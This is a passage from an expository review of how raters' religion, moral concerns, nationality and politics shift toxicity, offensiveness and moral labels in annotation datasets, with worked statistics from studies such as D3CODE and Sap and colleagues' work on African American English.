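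Cultural consensus theory, which Romney and colleagues developed for anthropologists, begins from a similar idea. An anthropologist may not know a community's answers to a set of questions, or who in the community knows them best. The theory estimates both from the pattern of agreement. It assumes that one set of correct answers applies to everyone, that people answer independently given those answers, and that a person's chance of knowing the answer is the same for every question.

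A person's "competence", D, is the probability of knowing an answer instead of guessing it. For questions with L possible answers, two people with competences D₁ and D₂ should give the same answer with probability

D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

With three people, the method can calculate each person's competence from how often their answers match. Suppose that on a long true-or-false test Ana and Ben match on 78% of questions, Ana and Carla on 74%, and Ben and Carla on 71%. Correcting for guesses gives 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, each of which is the product of that pair's competences. Ana's competence squared is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. Ben's is 0.7 and Carla's is 0.6. The method then infers the answers by giving more weight to the more competent people.

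The method works well when people know the answers. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the real answer key, and the method recovered the correct answer to 39 questions. The exception was a statement that the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton, which most of the students wrongly thought was true. With 41 people, almost all the estimated probabilities were very close to 0 or 1, so a high probability did not rule out a mistake that most of the students shared.

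The researchers also analyzed how 24 people in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases as contagious or not. All 24 agreed on nine of the diseases, and the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. Yet 17 of the 24 said polio was not contagious. An answer that follows this majority would be a good record of what people in the town believed, but it would be medically wrong.

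The theory includes a check on whether a group has a shared view. Researchers look for one pattern, several times as strong as the next, in the table of agreement between people. In judgments of whether diseases were contagious, the strongest pattern explained 69% of the variation and the next explained 8%. When 23 people said whether the same diseases required hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%. Romney and colleagues concluded that the town had no coherent shared belief about remedies.

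Passing the check does not explain why people agree. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), researchers had each of two language models play four different people from each of 20 countries and choose sides in 310 scenarios. A ratio above 3 between the two strongest patterns in the answers counts as evidence of a single culture. The median ratios for the two models were 23.3 and 22.2. Every country passed, even though the four sets of answers that formed each consensus came from the same model.

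Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, use the theory to compare language models with survey respondents. They caution that a high competence score means the answers are close to the majority's pattern, not that they reflect better cultural knowledge. For moral labels, the theory can help establish what a community believes, but not whether that belief is the intended value.

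### Can a pool reveal its own mistakes?

The fourth step would fail if a project could detect shared errors without going outside the pool. One possibility is to also ask raters how other people will answer. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) uses such predictions together with people's own answers.

Raters' predictions of how others will label a post can reveal knowledge that a majority vote would hide. Suppose 30 of 100 raters recognize a phrase in the post as a coded insult and the other 70 don't. The 30 know that the insult is obscure and predict that 30% of the pool will call the post harmful. The 70 see nothing wrong with the phrase and predict 5%. The average prediction is 12.5%, but the actual share is 30%. The "harmful" label is more popular than the pool predicted, which suggests that some raters know something the others don't.

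This improves on counting votes, but it depends on a minority with a different view. If all 100 raters miss the insult, they will all correctly predict agreement. The method also requires new information, in this case the predictions. So do asking raters for their reasons, checking their labels against known answers and hiring people from elsewhere. These methods may expose a shared prior, but none relies on agreement alone.

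### What if the community decides what is wrong?

A moral relativist could reject the idea of a shared error. If moral truth is whatever a community accepts, and everyone in a community accepts spanking, then spanking isn't wrong there. On this view, raters who say so are correct, and the label should record the assumption they share.

The argument does not require universal moral facts. *Jury Theorems* points out that a moral fact constructed by a society can also serve as the standard of correctness, as long as it exists before the vote and does not depend on who votes. Ten raters can misreport what their society accepts. But if the raters' verdict were true by definition, they could never be wrong, so their agreement would not be evidence of anything.

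How much the relativist's point matters for a label depends on whether a population, a theory or a policy sets the label's intended value.

If a label is meant to record a population's view, such as what American parents think of spanking, the relativist is largely right, because the parents' shared priors are part of what the label should measure. The remaining risk is that the raters don't represent American parents. Ten members of one church could agree perfectly and still differ from most parents in the country.

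A single label can also misrepresent a divided population. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticizes several datasets, including *Social Chemistry 101*, for using majority votes as correct answers and treating disagreement about norms as noise. If 60% of parents accept spanking and 40% don't, an accurate record would show the split.

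Suppose instead that the designers choose a moral theory under which the label should record whether an action reduces a child's well-being. Parents' approval of spanking doesn't establish whether spanking does this, just as the Guatemalan answers didn't establish whether polio spreads. Even a relativist can accept this, since the question is about the action's effects and not a community's approval. Relativism might still be a reason to object to the theory. Moral theories are controversial, and the designers who choose one may have shared priors of their own. But once they have chosen it, raters can misapply it, and similar raters can make the same mistakes.

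A website might ban posts that endorse hitting children, and a user might write that a good smack never hurt anyone. The rule clearly covers this post, but raters who regard a smack as ordinary discipline may not think of it as "hitting" and may all let the post through. Their labels would be wrong under the policy, even if their community saw nothing wrong with the post and even if the policy was unwise.

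Some labeling policies define a label partly by how people would react. Perspective API's definition of a toxic comment includes being likely to make someone leave a discussion, so the correct label depends partly on the website's readers. If the raters resemble one another but not those readers, they may agree on a wrong prediction of how the readers would react.

Sometimes the intended value is too vaguely defined for a rater to be wrong. The two psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries used the same written scale but had different ideas of what a good response required. Both positions are defensible, and Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the scores produces a standard that neither psychiatrist holds. A larger panel could show which view is more common among psychiatrists, but that would settle the disagreement only if the label was meant to record the profession's majority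 view.

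## How religion, moral concerns and national culture shift judgments

The argument about shared priors assumes that people with a common background have similar ideas of what is harmful or wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking people with different beliefs, or from different countries, to rate toxic and offensive comments. Religion, moral concerns and nationality all shift the average rating. These shifts are small compared with the differences between individuals, but they can change the label on a comment that raters disagree about.

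### Religion and toxic comments

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read sets of 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and rated how toxic they personally found each one, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The survey covered 107,620 comments, with five ratings for each.

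All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary comments, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately included many comments of a kind that had divided raters in a pilot study.

Participants then answered questions about themselves. One question was how important religion was in their lives, and 31% answered "very important" while 32% answered "not important". To see which traits went with stricter ratings, the researchers counted "moderately toxic" or higher as a toxic verdict and modeled each participant's share of such verdicts. The model adds up contributions from a person's traits:

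log-odds of a toxic verdict = baseline + 0.610 (if religion is very important) + 0.497 (if LGBTQ+) + 0.285 (if a parent) + …

The odds of a toxic verdict are the chance of that verdict divided by the chance of the opposite one, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so religion's contribution of 0.610 multiplies them by e^0.610, or 1.84. If two people have the same other traits, the one who considers religion very important has 1.84 times the odds of calling a random comment toxic.

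This odds ratio was the largest for any trait in the model. The ratios rose with the importance of religion, from 1.22 for "not too important" to 1.57 for "somewhat important" and 1.84 for "very important", all compared with "not important". The model also includes political affiliation, so differences between conservatives and liberals don't fully explain the effect of religion.

### What the odds ratio means for one comment

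An odds ratio of 1.84 doesn't make a toxic verdict 1.84 times as likely. The change in probability depends on how the comment would fare without it:

| Chance that a non-religious rater calls the comment toxic | Odds | Odds × 1.84 | Chance for a very religious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.46 | 32% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.84 | 65% |
| 90% | 9.00 | 16.56 | 94% |

The gap is about 15 percentage points for a comment that splits non-religious raters evenly, but only about 4 points for one that nearly all of them would label the same way, whether harmless or toxic.

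A majority vote can widen the gap. If five raters voted independently on the comment in the 20% row, a majority would label it toxic about 6% of the time if all five were non-religious, and about 18% of the time if all five were very religious.

These calculations, like Kumar and colleagues' model, assume that religion has the same effect on every comment. The model has no term for the comment itself, so, in the terms of the earlier model of a single rating, it estimates a group's severity but not its reading of a particular item. Religious raters might be much stricter about blasphemy but no stricter about insults to politicians, and the odds ratio would average the two effects.

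The effect may vary with content. When religious participants found a comment toxic, they were more likely than others to select each type of toxicity listed, but the increase was largest for profanity and threats. For people who considered religion very important, the odds ratio was 1.88 for threats and 1.31 for attacks on someone's identity.

The religious effect could also arise because some people prefer strong answers to any question. They would be more likely to call religion "very important" and a comment "very toxic", even if the two were unrelated. Another survey question gives some evidence against this explanation. Participants who thought technology had a "very negative" impact on people's lives were less likely than neutral participants to call comments toxic (odds ratio 0.80). A general preference for strong answers should have raised their odds.

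Religion is a poor guide to an individual's judgments. Kumar and colleagues tried to predict which comments people would not want to see by setting a cutoff on the Perspective API score. A single cutoff for everyone was right 37% of the time, and grouping people by how important religion was to them, with a separate cutoff for each group, raised this to at most 41%. Setting a cutoff for each person raised it to 68%, but the researchers appear to have chosen and tested each person's cutoff on the same ratings, which would inflate that figure.

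The survey also didn't ask about people's religion, which could matter a great deal for comments about a particular faith. *The disciplinary soul of AI* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a project in Bangladesh in which three Hindu and three Muslim raters scored the toxicity of more than 4,000 posts about religious conflict. One post claimed that hijab and peace were hard to combine and told readers to ban one or the other. It named no victim and didn't explicitly threaten violence, so under the project's rules it called for a low score of two or three out of ten. But a young woman rating the post recognized it as the kind of threat that had come before real violence.

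Ahmed attributes this to her growing up in the community concerned. If so, her background gave her knowledge that other raters might lack. But this is one rater's reaction to one post, and Ahmed's essay doesn't compare the scores of the Hindu and Muslim raters.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

The D3CODE dataset makes it possible to compare countries. Davani and colleagues grouped its roughly 4,300 raters from 21 countries into eight regions. They took 4,554 English comments from two older toxicity datasets. Half were likely to cause disagreement, 40% mentioned a group defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation, and 10% expressed a moral sentiment. Each participant rated 35 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people from every region rated each comment.

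Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, found the highest average offensiveness ratings in the Arab countries (1.19, where 0 means not offensive at all) and Latin America (1.13). The lowest were in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. The differences remained when the researchers controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status.

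The gap between the highest and lowest regions was only 0.39 points. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. The remaining variance, roughly 57%, came from the comments and from unexplained variation. Raters from one country can therefore disagree widely about what is offensive.

China's 176 participants gave an average rating below 0.6, and two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50 years old, a larger share than in any other country. Davani and colleagues could not tell whether the low ratings reflected Chinese norms or something peculiar to this sample. The regional differences remained when they left China out.

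Half of the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive language", which mentioned profanity and vulgar language meant to insult someone. Regional differences were somewhat smaller in this group but still clear. As in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, a short definition left room for raters' own views.

Language may explain some of the regional differences. Participants could say that they didn't understand a comment, and people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. The gap more plausibly arose because some participants elsewhere rated comments they only partly understood, since Americans are unlikely to have understood the English comments less well than people in Vietnam.

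A few comments divided the regions in ways that general strictness can't explain. In one, the writer asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changed God's law. A majority of raters called the comment offensive in the Arab countries, the Indian region, Latin America and North America, but not in Sub-Saharan Africa, Oceania, the Sinosphere or Western Europe. Yet overall, raters in Sub-Saharan Africa rated comments as more offensive than North Americans did.

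This looks like a group-by-item difference, one that appears on some items but is absent or reversed on others. The evidence from this comment is weak, because two people could make up a regional majority and the researchers picked the comment as one of the most divisive in the dataset. The evidence for whole categories of comments is better. Regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned social groups than about the other comments, even though Davani and colleagues had chosen half of the dataset for its potential to cause disagreement.

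### Concern for Care and Purity

After rating the comments, participants completed a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, according to which people's moral judgments rest on a few basic concerns. The questionnaire contains 36 statements about six concerns: Care, Equality, Proportionality, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Participants responded to each statement on a five-point scale, and the researchers combined the responses into a score from 1 to 5 for each concern.

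Care is about avoiding physical and emotional harm to others. One of its statements is "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard." Purity is about avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

Davani and colleagues used these scores to test for mediation, which means that one variable is linked to another partly through a third. Here, living in a particular region might go with a stronger concern for Care, which in turn might go with higher offensiveness ratings. The test looks for three links:

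1. Ratings differ between regions.
2. Care scores differ between regions.
3. People with higher Care scores give higher ratings than other people in the same region.

The part of a regional difference in ratings that Care accounts for is the difference in average Care scores multiplied by the effect of Care on ratings. For example, if the average Care score is half a point higher in one region than in another, and each point of Care adds 0.14 to a person's ratings, Care accounts for 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 points of the difference in ratings. If the whole difference is 0.39 points, the other 0.32 must come from something else.

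The 0.14 is Davani and colleagues' estimate for people who differ from their own country's average, but the half-point difference is invented. The average mediated effects they found were smaller than the one in this example, at 0.034 points for Care and 0.007 for Purity, ignoring the sign. Both were statistically significant, so Care and Purity help explain why regions differ, but they leave most of the difference unexplained.

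Mediation also doesn't prove that moral concerns cause the ratings. Participants answered the questionnaire after reading dozens of comments, many of them unpleasant, and this may have affected their answers. People in some regions may also tend to pick higher numbers on any scale, which could make Care appear to explain differences that come from this habit. In D3CODE, the participants who agreed most strongly with the statements on all six concerns came mainly from the Indian region, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries, which all had relatively high offensiveness ratings. But such a habit should affect all six concerns about equally, and Davani and colleagues report mediation only for Care and Purity.

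The researchers also separated each person's Care score into their country's average and their own deviation from it. The estimated effect was 0.27 points for the country average and 0.14 for individual deviations, but only the effect of individual deviations was statistically significant. With only 21 countries, the estimate for the country average was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers concluded that the country average mattered less, which these estimates don't really support. The result does show that Care matters among people who live in the same country, so even raters from several countries could have similar Care scores, and that similarity could affect their labels.

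Purity is connected to religion, so it might also help explain why religious Americans were stricter about toxic comments. But Kumar and colleagues didn't measure moral concerns, and Davani and colleagues didn't report their participants' religion.

### Cultural zones in eight datasets

Countries can differ in the age, gender and ethnicity of the people who sign up to rate comments, so an apparent cultural difference could have a demographic cause. Saakyan and colleagues checked for this in the eight safety datasets they found with information on both raters' demographics and their cultural background. They assigned each rater to a cultural zone, using country of birth or longest residence where possible.

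The zones come from the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which emphasize security, to self-expression values, which emphasize personal freedom and tolerance. Countries that are close on the map can be far apart geographically. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

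Saakyan and colleagues used a multilevel model, which separates differences between groups from differences between individual raters and between items:

rating = overall average + demographics + cultural zone + rater's own tendency + item's own level + noise

The model includes a term for each rater's own tendency, so that a few very strict people aren't mistaken for a strict culture, and a term for each item's level, because some items are worse than others. The researchers fitted the model with and without the cultural zones and tested whether including them improved the fit more than chance would.

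They did in six of the eight datasets, even with demographics already in the model. But adding the zones reduced the unexplained variance between raters by an average of only 4.6% across all eight. Most of the differences between raters remained after the model accounted for age, gender, zone and, where available, ethnicity.

Two of the six positive results are less convincing than the others. The largest reduction, 18.5%, came from CulturalFrames, in which people judged whether AI-generated images were stereotyped. Raters from different cultures saw different images, so the reduction could reflect differences between the images rather than between cultures. PRISM has a similar problem because participants rated their own conversations with chatbots. In the other four datasets, people from different countries rated the same items, and the reductions ranged from 1.1% to 6.5%.

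Culture may still matter in the two datasets that showed no effect. In NLPositionality, nearly all the raters came from one zone, which left little to compare. In DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images, cultural zone predicted safety ratings on its own but added nothing once demographics were in the model. Ethnicity and country of birth overlap, so the model may have been unable to separate their effects.

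### Items that only one group finds unsafe

A cultural effect on average ratings could change many labels or few. To estimate how many, Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by whether their values were secular or traditional and whether they emphasized survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one group would judge it unsafe, so that a pool of raters without that group would label it safe.

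One comment in D3CODE called something "disgusting" and asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to wise up. All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries found it at least slightly offensive, while none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did.

Five people are a small sample, so for each group the researchers estimated the probability that more than half of all similar raters would call the item unsafe. They started by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updated this with the votes. Five unsafe votes out of five give a probability of 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%, and none out of eight gives 0.5⁹, or 0.2%.

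An item's score for a group is the probability that this group's majority finds it unsafe, multiplied by the probabilities that the other groups' majorities find it safe. For the comment on the Catholic Church, these two groups alone give

0.984 × (1 − 0.002) = 0.98

Saakyan and colleagues counted an item as culturally sensitive if the score was above 0.5 for one group. They could apply the method to six datasets:

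| Dataset | Items with enough raters | Culturally sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 13.9% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 13.1% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 11.1% |
| NLPositionality | 9 | 11.1% |
| D3CODE | 4,453 | 10.9% |
| Severity | 66 | 3.0% |

This is the basis for their estimate of roughly 10%, which is a share of all items, although their conclusion describes it as a share of the unsafe ones. The NLPositionality figure means very little because it represents one item out of nine.

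The result depends heavily on the threshold. When the minimum score was raised from 0.5 to 0.7, the overall rate fell to about 3%. The comment on the Catholic Church would easily pass at either threshold, but many of the other items score close to the cutoff.

Some of the items flagged as culturally sensitive may have been flagged only by chance. The method accepts groups with as few as three raters. If two of the three raters in one group call an item unsafe and none in the other group do, the score is 0.64, which is enough to flag it. Even with no cultural difference, if every rater had a 30% chance of calling an item unsafe, the method would flag about 17% of items rated by two groups of three. But most items had more raters, and the method still flagged 13.1% of the items in DICES-990, a set of chatbot conversations with an average of 52 raters per item. Chance is therefore unlikely to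 explain the whole result.

In D3CODE, 289 of the 485 sensitive items were unsafe only according to raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries. General strictness probably explains part of this difference. A group that is stricter about everything will often be the only one to object to a borderline comment, even if it has no special view of the subject.

But which group is stricter varies from case to case. A comment in CREHate, a hate-speech dataset, congratulated Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular countries that emphasize self-expression considered it hateful, compared with one of five from secular countries that emphasize survival. A pool drawn only from the second group would probably have labeled it not hateful.

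Saakyan and colleagues describe their figures as a rough estimate. They acknowledge that using a person's country as a stand-in for their culture is crude. It ignores differences within countries, and the four groups combine places as different as East Asia and Orthodox Europe. The datasets also didn't recruit evenly from all four groups, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Calling these items "missed harms" also assumes that one group's objection is enough to make an item unsafe. That could be a sensible rule for a company that wants to avoid offending any large group of users. But if the label is meant to record the view of most users worldwide, "safe" might be correct for many of these items.

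### The evidence on moral labels

There is much less evidence on explicitly moral labels, such as whether a text is about fairness or loyalty, than on toxicity. The two kinds of label are related, and Davani and colleagues treat offensiveness as a moral judgment about which language is acceptable. But judging a comment to be wrong is different from identifying the moral concern it expresses, and a rater's background might affect one more than the other.

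In the most direct test, *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018), nearly 250 students read political news articles and chose the most prominent moral concern in each. Some students had only an hour of online training, while others took a year-long seminar with weekly practice. Agreement was very low in every group. The average alpha between two raters was 0.14 for the students with the most training and 0.11 for those with the least.

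The researchers then compared agreement across 9,869 pairs of raters. Pairs agreed more when they had similar views on how society should treat outsiders, rule breakers and people in need. Pairs who shared a gender, a political affiliation or a similar level of concern for fairness also agreed more, but the effect was smaller. Similarity in the other moral concerns, including care and sanctity (also called purity), made no detectable difference.

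This fits the argument that people with similar beliefs produce similar labels, but the effect is weak. The model's 23 predictors together explained only 5.6% of the variation in agreement, and the strongest was the variety of words in the articles, not a characteristic of the raters. The statistical tests probably also overstate the certainty of the results, because each student appears in many pairs.

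Earlier studies of moral content mostly reported reliability above 0.7, often with only two or three raters. Weber and colleagues suspect that raters in such small teams adapt to one another during training, which raises agreement without making the labels more valid. But their own best-trained students also met every week and still hardly agreed. The material may also explain the difference, because news articles rarely moralize openly, while several of the earlier studies used television programs or film plots, where cruelty and disloyalty are easier to see.

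Other moral datasets provide only limited evidence of these effects. The 57 raters for *That is Unacceptable* completed a questionnaire about their moral concerns, and their answers varied widely among people of the same gender, generation or role. Balancing a pool of raters on those traits may therefore do little to balance its moral views. *MFTCXplain* recorded the psychological traits of its five raters but left the effect of those traits on the labels to future research.

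A larger pool of raters doesn't help show how their judgments differ if they label different texts. In *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), 23 trained raters assigned moral categories to tweets, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was low to moderate. Some of them never labeled the same tweet, so differences between their labels could come from either the tweets or the raters.

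## How politics and social attitudes shift judgments

Raters' politics can lead them to judge one kind of post more leniently than other raters do and another kind more strictly. Averaging over all posts then hides the difference, and a study's result depends heavily on which posts and questions it includes.

### Racist remarks and African American English

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 US workers on Mechanical Turk to rate 15 posts. Because the platform's workers are mostly White and liberal, the researchers used a preliminary survey to find workers from other groups. The final pool was 59% liberal and 29% conservative, and 85% White and 13% Black.

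Five of the posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. One of these began "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off". The last five contained swear words but insulted no group.

Participants rated how offensive and how racist they found each post, then answered questions about their politics and attitudes. These included the Modern Racism Scale, which measures racist beliefs by how much people agree with statements such as "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States."

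The table shows how these answers correlated with ratings of racism. A positive number means that people who scored higher on the trait gave higher ratings.

| Trait | Anti-Black posts | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | not significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | not significant |

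The correlations for anti-Black posts are large for this kind of research. Squaring them shows that politics is associated with 19% of the variation in ratings and racist beliefs with 33%. For posts in African American English, the signs reverse, but the correlations are tiny. Politics accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how racist people rated these posts, and it had no significant link with how offensive people found them.

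A second study used more posts (571) and fewer raters (173). The posts included 113 anti-Black posts and 270 in African American English. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black raters judged each post. This time conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more racist and more offensive than liberals did, but politics made no significant difference to ratings of the anti-Black posts. Raters with stronger racist beliefs still found the anti-Black posts less racist.

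Neither study therefore shows a strong political reversal by itself. The first has a large effect on anti-Black posts and almost none on African American English, while the second has one only on African American English. The second study had far fewer raters, so it could have missed a difference on anti-Black posts.

Swearing may explain part of the second result, since conservatives may have been reacting to particular words more than to the dialect. The dialect posts in the first study contained no swear words, but many in the second did, and some contained slurs. Conservatives in the first study found the harmless swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.17). Conservatives in the second study gave especially high racism ratings to dialect posts with a version of the N-word that Black speakers sometimes use in a friendly way.

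The direction is still consistent. Wherever politics made a significant difference, conservatives were milder on anti-Black posts and stricter on African American English.

### One pool, two opposite errors

This pattern is a group-by-item difference. Suppose that a liberal pool and a conservative pool give these average racism ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Post | Liberal pool | Conservative pool | Difference |
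|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black remark | 4.2 | 3.2 | −1.0 |
| Harmless post in African American English | 1.2 | 1.6 | +0.4 |

The two differences average −0.3. This is the severity difference, and it means the conservative pool is slightly milder overall. Subtracting it from each difference leaves −0.7 for the first post and +0.7 for the second, which is the group-by-item difference. Adding 0.3 to every conservative rating would remove the severity difference but not the group-by-item difference.

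Raters within each pool could differ by only a few tenths of a point, which would give both pools high agreement scores. Yet a filter trained on the conservative pool's ratings would let through more anti-Black remarks and flag more ordinary posts by Black users than one trained on the liberal pool's.

The table doesn't show which pool is closer to the intended value. A liberal pool can also share assumptions, and might rate a clumsy remark too high. A high rating is harder to defend for the dialect posts in the first study, because none of them mentions race or insults a group.

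Opposite effects can also disappear when researchers combine ratings from different posts. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, simulated two groups of raters who disagreed about which of two comments was toxic. The groups' ratings differed clearly on each comment, but when the ratings of both comments were combined, each group had a similar mix of high and low ratings and the difference was no longer visible.

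### Whose ratings Perspective API matched

Sap and colleagues also compared their second set of ratings with Perspective API's toxicity scores from October 2021. For each attitude, they split raters into those above and below the average and checked which group's ratings correlated more closely with those scores.

For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). For posts in African American English, the scores were closer to the racism ratings of people with traditional values and of people who cared about correct English. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly on either kind of post.

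Sap and colleagues conclude that the service seemed to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts, much as raters with racist beliefs did. The correlations can't show this, because they would be the same whether or not the service scored every post too low by a fixed amount. People who scored low on racist beliefs may also have given nearly all the anti-Black posts high ratings, which would leave little variation for the service's scores to correlate with.

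The researchers describe the comparison as a pilot study. It provides reasonable evidence that a toxicity score can match some people's views better than others', but weak evidence that Perspective API learned racist beliefs from its raters.

### Ordinary comments and divisive topics

Politics seems to matter less in broad samples of comments. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos reanalyzed the toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues' survey of 17,280 Americans. They looked for polarization rather than comparing average ratings. A comment's ratings are polarized when they form separate peaks, such as several 1s and several 5s.

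None of the political groups (liberals, conservatives or independents) differed significantly from random groups of the same size in how many separate peaks their ratings had. If politics explained these splits, ratings from a single political group should have fewer peaks.

The method compares ratings within each comment, so opposite effects on different comments can't cancel out. But it needs at least three ratings from one group, and most comments in the survey had only five ratings in total. The comparison used just 1,449 ratings by liberals and 1,021 by conservatives, and could easily have missed a modest effect, especially if few comments touched on politically divisive subjects.

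*Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025) did find a political pattern in ratings on a divisive subject. One Democrat, one Republican and one independent labeled each of 3,750 YouTube comments on news videos about LGBTQ+ issues as positive, negative or neutral toward LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. Democrats and independents agreed more with each other (kappa 0.48) than either group did with Republicans (0.41 for Democrats, 0.40 for independents).

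One comment celebrated a boycott with the slogan "go woke go broke". The Republican rater labeled it positive, while the other two labeled it negative. The Republican may have understood the comment but had a different idea of what counts as support.

The gaps in kappa are small, and the study has no baseline for them. Each comment had only one rater from each political group, so we can't tell how often two Republicans would have agreed. Pofcher and colleagues conclude that politics affected disagreement more than sexual orientation did, because kappa between LGBTQ+ and other raters was 0.45. The comparison is weak because 0.45 is only slightly above the figures for Republicans, and the study has no measure of agreement within groups.

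The researchers also trained a separate language model on each group's labels and ran the models on 150,000 new comments. The models agreed with one another more than the raters had, but the pattern remained. Kappa was 0.67 between the Democratic and independent models and 0.57 between the Republican model and each of the others.

The earlier model of a rating roughly predicts this, if training averages out individual noise but not a group's shared interpretation. The three models also started from the same language model, which probably made them more alike.

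### Judging a post and wanting it removed

Some research suggests that the parties hardly disagree about hate speech. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, surveyed 3,357 Americans in December 2023. Each participant read four descriptions of a series of social media posts and decided whether to remove the posts and whether to deactivate the account.

The descriptions randomly varied four details:

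- whether the posts targeted Black, White, Jewish or Palestinian people
- whether they contained criticism, uncivil language, dehumanizing language or incitement
- the writer's political party
- whether the writer was a private citizen, an elected official or a college professor

Because the details varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the decisions.

Republicans and Democrats had similar priorities. Both were more likely to remove posts targeting Black or Jewish people than posts targeting White people, and both became stricter as the language grew more extreme. The main exception was that Democrats, but not Republicans, treated speech against Palestinians more strictly than speech against White people.

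The parties differed mainly in how much they wanted to remove. For most kinds of post, Democrats were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to choose removal or deactivation. They were even stricter about posts that targeted White people.

But the gap varied from 4.1 points for deactivating an account over mere criticism to 24.9 points for removing dehumanizing posts. A difference in how severe the two groups are can produce some of this variation, because they have little room to differ when both rarely choose a penalty.

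The result seems to conflict with Sap and colleagues' finding that conservatives saw much less racism in anti-Black posts. But Solomon and colleagues told participants whom the posts targeted and how extreme they were, which raters normally have to decide for themselves. Someone asked to rate "Where is white history month?" must first decide whether it is an attack on Black people or a sincere question, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on how to treat an attack.

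Deciding whether to remove content, unlike rating how racist it is, also requires a view on whether platforms should delete speech that people consider harmful. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* separates this view from judgments of the content itself. In the experiment, 1,120 Democrats and Republicans saw headlines that they were told were false. Even when Republicans accepted this, they were half as likely as Democrats to want the headlines removed. A dataset that used "remove" to mean "false" would record this difference in values as a disagreement about facts.

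The content of a post can still matter more than politics. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed 2,622 Germans and Americans eight mock posts each. The type of message and how extreme it was affected judgments most. Munzert and colleagues also found signs that partisans favored their own side, whereas the writer's party made no difference in the survey by Solomon and colleagues.

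### When raters on the right see more hate speech

If conservatives were simply more lenient, they would apply the label "hate speech" less often than liberals. Two studies found the opposite.

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, asked 109 US workers to label tweets directed at seven public figures, with a focus on hatred of women. In the first round, which used yes-or-no labels, right-leaning raters marked 41.5% of tweets as hate speech and left-leaning raters marked 28.9%. In a second round with several categories of hate speech, the figures were 68.1% and 45.4%.

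Left-leaning raters also matched the researchers' own labels more often, at 70% versus 63% in the first round. Hettiachchi and colleagues call this accuracy, though they acknowledge that their labels, which three of them produced, are not a perfect standard. If those three shared more assumptions with the left-leaning raters, that alone could explain the better match. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (2025) warns that researchers often conflate disagreement between raters with bias.

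Right-leaning raters may have been stricter partly because they felt more protective of women, but the study did not test whether this explained the political gap. Benevolent sexism is the view that women are pure or delicate and need men's protection. Raters who scored higher on it tended to label more tweets as hate speech, with a correlation of 0.34 in the first round and 0.50 in the second. The correlations for hostile sexism, or open resentment of women, were only 0.12 and 0.13.

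The other study, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), concerns the 2024 US election. In it, 34 Mechanical Turk workers labeled 1,000 posts from the social network X, with three workers per post. They decided separately whether each post contained conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. Workers further to the political right used the hate-speech label more often, with a correlation of about 0.14.

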